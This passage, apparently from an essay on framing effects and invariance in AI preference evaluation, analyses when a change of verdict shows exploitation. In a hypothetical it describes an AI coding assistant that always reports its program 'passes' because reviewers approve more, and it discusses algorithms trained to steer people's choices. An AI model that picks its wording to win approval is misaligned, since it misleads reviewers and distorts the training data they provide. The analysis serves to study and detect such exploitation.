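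An invariance failure supports only the claim that a different presentation could change a person's verdict. To show that the presenter exploited the verdict, we also need to know how he chose the presentation. Even an exploited verdict can be correct. A surgeon might quote survival figures only because they make patients agree to surgery, but the patient might still choose surgery after careful thought.

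### A presenter who can pick the frame

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 72% of participants chose the sure option when they read how many people would be saved, and 22% chose it when they read how many would die. An official who wants the public to support the sure option, and who can pick the frame, can therefore change support by 50 percentage points, enough to decide a vote.

The 50-point gap is not evidence about anyone's intentions, because people who respond to frames this way will produce it whether the person presenting the programs is honest or scheming. Tversky and Kahneman found it without trying to win support for either program.

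The gap also doesn't show which verdict is mistaken. If 60% of people would choose the sure option after full consideration, the first description raises support by 12 points and the second lowers it by 38. If 30% would choose it, the first raises support by 42 points and the second lowers it by 8. Any figure from 22% to 72% is equally consistent with the results, and so are figures outside that range if both descriptions mislead people in the same direction. Both programs save 200 people on average, so comparing their averages doesn't show which choice is right either.

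Of every 100 people who read about lives saved, 72 chose the sure option. If the two groups were alike, at most 22 of those 72 would also have chosen it after reading about deaths, so at least 50 of the 72 verdicts (69%) depended on the description. With an effect of the size found in the Many Labs replications, roughly 64% against 36%, the minimum falls to 28 of 64 (44%).

A developer who trains a reward model on such verdicts may give the sure option a high or a low score depending on the frame. A common method chooses the scores g(A) and g(B) so that:

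P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g(A) − g(B)))

If evaluators read only about lives saved, the sure option's 72% support gives it a score 0.94 higher than the gamble's. If they read only about deaths, its 22% support gives it a score 1.27 lower. A reward model that doesn't take the frame into account will represent either gap as a difference between the programs.

### When a failure is evidence of exploitation

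An invariance failure is good evidence of exploitation when four conditions hold together:

- The presentations are information-equivalent, meaning that the presenter's choice between them tells the evaluator nothing relevant to her verdict.
- The evaluator accepts that they present the same case when she sees them side by side.
- Her verdicts differ by more than they would if she judged the same presentation twice.
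- The presenter selected the presentation for its effect on her.

When two descriptions give different information, a change of verdict may be the right response. An evaluator who approves of a drug because it halves deaths may reasonably change her mind on learning that it cuts them from 2% to 1%. A presenter who gives only the first figure may well be misleading her, but the evidence for this is that he left out a relevant fact, not that her verdicts differ.

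The evaluator's acceptance matters because an investigator might otherwise dismiss a distinction the evaluator cares about. The linguist Bart Geurts argued in 2011 that the two descriptions of the sure option in the disease problem differ in meaning, because we can call the rescue of 200 people good but would hardly call 400 deaths good. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that a difference in meaning matters if the descriptions convey the same information, but some evaluators may agree with Geurts. Many people who switched in Deborah Frisch's experiments didn't think the two versions should be treated alike.

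In AI evaluation, the instructions can settle some of these cases. If a developer asks an evaluator to judge only accuracy, she can hardly justify giving the same text a higher mark because its layout is more attractive. If the developer asks which answer she prefers, the layout may be a good reason for her choice.

Repeated judgements of the same wording show how often an evaluator's verdict changes through ordinary inconsistency. Suppose she prefers answer A with probability p each time she reads the same two answers. If her judgements are independent, she gives different verdicts on two occasions with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.7 this is 42%, so switching 42% of the time between two wordings would be no evidence that the wording affected her.

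A presenter benefits only if more people switch towards one option than towards the other. In the disease experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, nearly all the people who switched chose the gamble when the description was about deaths, which is unlikely to happen by chance. As a baseline, investigators can also measure how often verdicts change under a neutral paraphrase, which rewords the description without favouring either option.

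The hardest thing to establish is how the presenter chose the presentation. Suppose he describes his preferred option in flattering terms in ten consecutive reports. An honest presenter who picked his wording at random would do this about one time in a thousand, while a strategic presenter who chose flattering terms 95% of the time would do it 60% of the time. On these assumptions, a strategic presenter is about 600 times as likely as an honest one to produce the ten reports.

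But honest people don't pick their wording at random. In Sher and McKenzie's experiment, 81% of the people who preferred the sure option described its outcome as lives saved, though they had no apparent reason to manipulate anyone. An honest presenter with this habit would produce ten flattering reports in a row 12% of the time, so the ratio falls to about 5 to 1. A better test would be to change which wording wins approval while keeping the facts the same. A presenter who then changes his wording to match is probably selecting it for its effect.

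### Consistent verdicts can still be exploited

If a presenter hides a treatment's worst side effect, the patient might agree to the treatment whether she is given survival or mortality figures. Her verdict passes the test of description invariance because both descriptions leave out the same fact. A presenter might also get consistent verdicts by choosing which question to ask first, if the evaluator has no settled ranking and sticks to her first answer.

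Consistency can even result from failing to notice things that matter. McKenzie and colleagues describe a patient who lost his sight at the age of three and regained it through surgery forty years later. He has trouble seeing depth in pictures, so he doesn't see a well-known illusion in which two drawings of identical tabletops appear to have different shapes, but the same trouble causes him problems elsewhere. Similarly, an evaluator who judged answers only by length would give the same verdict on any two wordings of equal length, but a presenter could exploit her by writing longer answers.

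### Strategic speakers

The argument that people can reasonably respond to wording depends on how speakers choose their words. If speakers usually say "85% lean" when beef is leaner than average, a listener has some reason to think the beef is lean. But a speaker who knows that listeners make this inference can say "85% lean" about any beef.

To see how much this matters, suppose that an AI coding assistant can report either that its program "passes 90% of the tests" or that it "fails 10% of the tests". The reviewer knows neither how hard the tests are nor how well programs usually do. Suppose, with invented figures, that cooperative speakers say "passes" about 80% of programs that are better than usual and 40% of programs that are worse. If she starts out thinking that the program is equally likely to be better or worse than usual, then after reading "passes" she should put the probability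 that it is better at:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%

After "fails", she should put it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%.

Now suppose that the assistant always says "passes" because reviewers approve more programs when it does. The word then carries no information, so the probability that the program is better than usual stays at 50%. A reviewer who interprets the word in the usual way will still put that probability at 67%. She is following a rule that works well with cooperative speakers, and the assistant exploits that rule to get her approval. So an evaluator whose verdict is exploited is not necessarily irrational.

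If half of all assistants always say "passes" and the other half are cooperative, the probability after "passes" is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. The probability after "fails" is still 25%, because only the cooperative assistants say it. So when some speakers are strategic, favourable wording loses much of its value as evidence, but unfavourable wording does not.

A reviewer who knows that the assistant always says "passes" should ignore its choice of words. For her, the two reports are information-equivalent, so the information defence no longer justifies responding to them differently. An investigator applying the condition of information equivalence therefore has to consider how the particular presenter chooses words, rather than how speakers usually do.

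For example, the credit card lobby reportedly insisted on the label "cash discount." A customer might take the label as a sign that the card price is the normal one, but the lobby would want the same label whatever the normal price was. Defaults can mislead people in a similar way. A retailer may preselect expensive delivery because it expects customers to take the default as advice.

### Algorithms that learn to steer people

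An algorithm can learn what influences people without anyone specifying it in advance. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained algorithms to steer people's choices in three simple tasks. In one, a person repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. The algorithm was trained to make the person choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Before each choice, it set which squares, if any, would pay, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task.

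Training an algorithm directly on people would have taken too long, so Dezfouli and colleagues first fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played a version without an adversary. They then trained the algorithm against this network, rewarding the algorithm each time the network chose the target. When they tested the algorithm on 157 people, those people chose the target on 70% of trials. With equal rewards assigned to each square, we might have expected about 50%.

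The algorithm tended to assign rewards to the target when a person was likely to choose it, and to the other square when she was unlikely to choose that one and so wouldn't see the reward. The target seemed more rewarding to someone who didn't know this, so favouring it was a sensible response. The algorithm exploited people by showing them a biased sample of the rewards, and comparing two wordings of the task wouldn't have revealed this.

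In another task, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw a rarer one. The algorithm could change only the order of the shapes. People made 11.7 errors on average with the algorithm's order and 9.5 with a random order. This is closer to an invariance test because both groups faced the same mix of shapes, but the difference was small. A person's readiness to press the key also depends on what she has just seen, so two orders of the same shapes are not two descriptions of one problem.

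The last task was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the algorithm decided how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one algorithm to earn as much as possible. It began with generous repayments to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. They trained another to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible, and it produced a smaller gap than random repayments did. Both algorithms chose repayments for their effect on people, but only the first did so at the person's expense.

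These were short, repetitive tasks with small payments, and the algorithms controlled rewards and timing rather than wording. The results show that an algorithm can learn to steer people from records of their behaviour, but not how well the method would work on someone carefully judging a research plan. More recently, *Position* (2025) argues that research on attacks against people who make decisions with AI advice must account for human factors. It introduces a timing-based attack that exploits the fact that people act in sequence.

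### Ratings, rankings and the choice of format

Developers also choose how evaluators give a verdict, such as by rating each answer on a scale or choosing the better of two. Procedure invariance requires both formats to produce the same ranking of the answers.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared the formats using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model that is now long out of date. Human annotators rated answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared them in pairs, with the option of calling the two answers equal. Bansal and colleagues report that the formats disagreed in almost 60% of 500 comparisons. Their detailed results divide up as follows:

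| Result of the two formats | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement therefore involved a tie. An annotator might give two good answers a 6 each and still prefer one when she has to compare them. Only the 14.2% are reversals like those found when people choose between options and then price them.

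Annotators using the same format also disagreed with each other. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choice between two answers with the majority choice of three others. They counted a match as 1 and a tie on one side only as one-half, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the agreement between ratings and rankings in the table is about 63% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. The comparison is rough, but it means the 60% figure alone doesn't show that the format affected verdicts beyond ordinary inconsistency.

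Bansal and colleagues found one pattern that a presenter could use. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings. The language model GPT-3.5 supplied both kinds of feedback. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People compared these answers with those of a reference model, and the table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate.

| Feedback used to train the reward model | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people rated answers |
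|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Rankings | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training on rankings looked about twice as good as training on ratings when people compared answers, but slightly worse when they rated them. A developer who wanted to promote the system trained on rankings could report only the comparisons, and every verdict he reported would be genuine. Bansal and colleagues published both results, so the gap between the results is not evidence that the researchers exploited anyone. The evidence for the pattern is limited because the test had 553 questions, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about four percentage points if people judged all of them.

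### Language models as referees

Using a language model as the evaluator doesn't avoid these problems, because language models are sensitive to framing too. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting personal obligations, then changed the wording in ways meant to leave the facts the same. On average, the models changed 28.6% of their decisions. In the main experiment, with three small open models, wording that emphasised particular values changed 36% to 47% of decisions, while neutral paraphrases changed 18% to 22%. More vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase. Hwang and colleagues report similar patterns in larger and closed models. Some of the value-laden wording may have conveyed different information, since one example replaces "a post with harmful ideology" with "a contested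 idea raising an open debate". But even neutral paraphrases changed enough decisions that a developer can't assume a language model is unaffected by framing.

Language models can also respond to how a menu is arranged. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments. The models reliably rejected an investment that was plainly worse than another. But moving an option, or adding a plainly worse third one, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original options to the other. This changed the final choice only when the model was nearly indifferent, which is likely to be common when two answers are close in quality. The models had to answer immediately in one word, so a model that reasons first might do better.

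A model's verdict can change without violating invariance. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked models to choose hotel rooms for a user. Several smaller models kept picking the first room listed regardless of what it offered, which is a clear failure. Larger models accepted higher prices for extras when the user was on a company-paid business trip, and lower prices when she was a student on a budget, which is a reasonable response to information about the user. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, found that models often endorse a general principle and then choose against it in specific cases. But some of those cases change the facts, such as whether a car that swerves to avoid five pedestrians hits one person or two.

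### Strict, permissive and conditional positions

On a strict view, following Tversky and Kahneman, a rational evaluator's verdict never depends on which of several equivalent wordings is used, so any failure shows that something is wrong. Kahneman wrote in 2002 that people susceptible to framing effects wish their minds could avoid them. If he is right, evaluators would want developers to catch these failures. The strict view is also easy to apply, because a developer can present each case in two ways and distrust any verdict that changes, without investigating anyone's motives. But this test shows only that wording could change the verdict. Someone who treats every failure as exploitation will accuse honest presenters whose evaluators happen to be inconsistent, and blame evaluators who responded sensibly to a cooperative speaker's wording.

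McKenzie and colleagues defend a permissive view, using the psychologist David Funder's 1987 distinction between errors, which are departures from a rational norm in a laboratory task, and mistakes, which have bad consequences in real life. The tabletop illusion is an error, but it comes from using depth cues that work well with real tables. To call someone's choice a mistake, we need to know what is in her interests. McKenzie and colleagues argue that an invariance test can't tell us this, and that if we already know it, we can judge her choice directly without the test. They also argue that typical framing effects aren't errors, partly because people often have no ranking of the options for their choices to contradict.

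This is a good defence of the evaluator, but it doesn't make her verdict useful to a developer, who treats it as a measurement of what she values. Suppose a thousand evaluators have no ranking of the two disease programs, and a presenter always describes them in terms of lives saved. Most choose the sure option. None of the evaluators has made a mistake, but the training data now record a preference that none of them holds. A developer could avoid this by keeping only the rankings that stay the same under every frame, but would then learn nothing about the two programs.

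The permissive view also relies on people's habits working well in ordinary life, where most speakers choose their words for reasons that are informative to listeners. Training that rewards a system for winning approval can instead favor wording that exploits those habits, much as an illustrator can exploit depth perception that works well on real objects. Habits that serve an evaluator well elsewhere may therefore not protect her from such a system.

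On the conditional view, a failure is evidence of exploitation only when the four conditions hold. The view allows for evaluators who learn something from the wording, as the permissive view does, and still lets us say that a presenter exploited an evaluator who made no mistake. But it requires evidence that evaluators and outsiders rarely have. An evaluator usually sees one wording, and can't tell which others the system might have used or why it didn't use them. A defender of the strict view can fairly object that a developer who waits for proof of selection will keep training on distorted verdicts.

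The developer can exclude a verdict from training before showing that it was exploited. He only needs good reason to think that an equivalent presentation would have reversed it. Showing exploitation also requires evidence of how the system came to use the presentation it did, such as a record of the wordings it tried during training and the score each one received.
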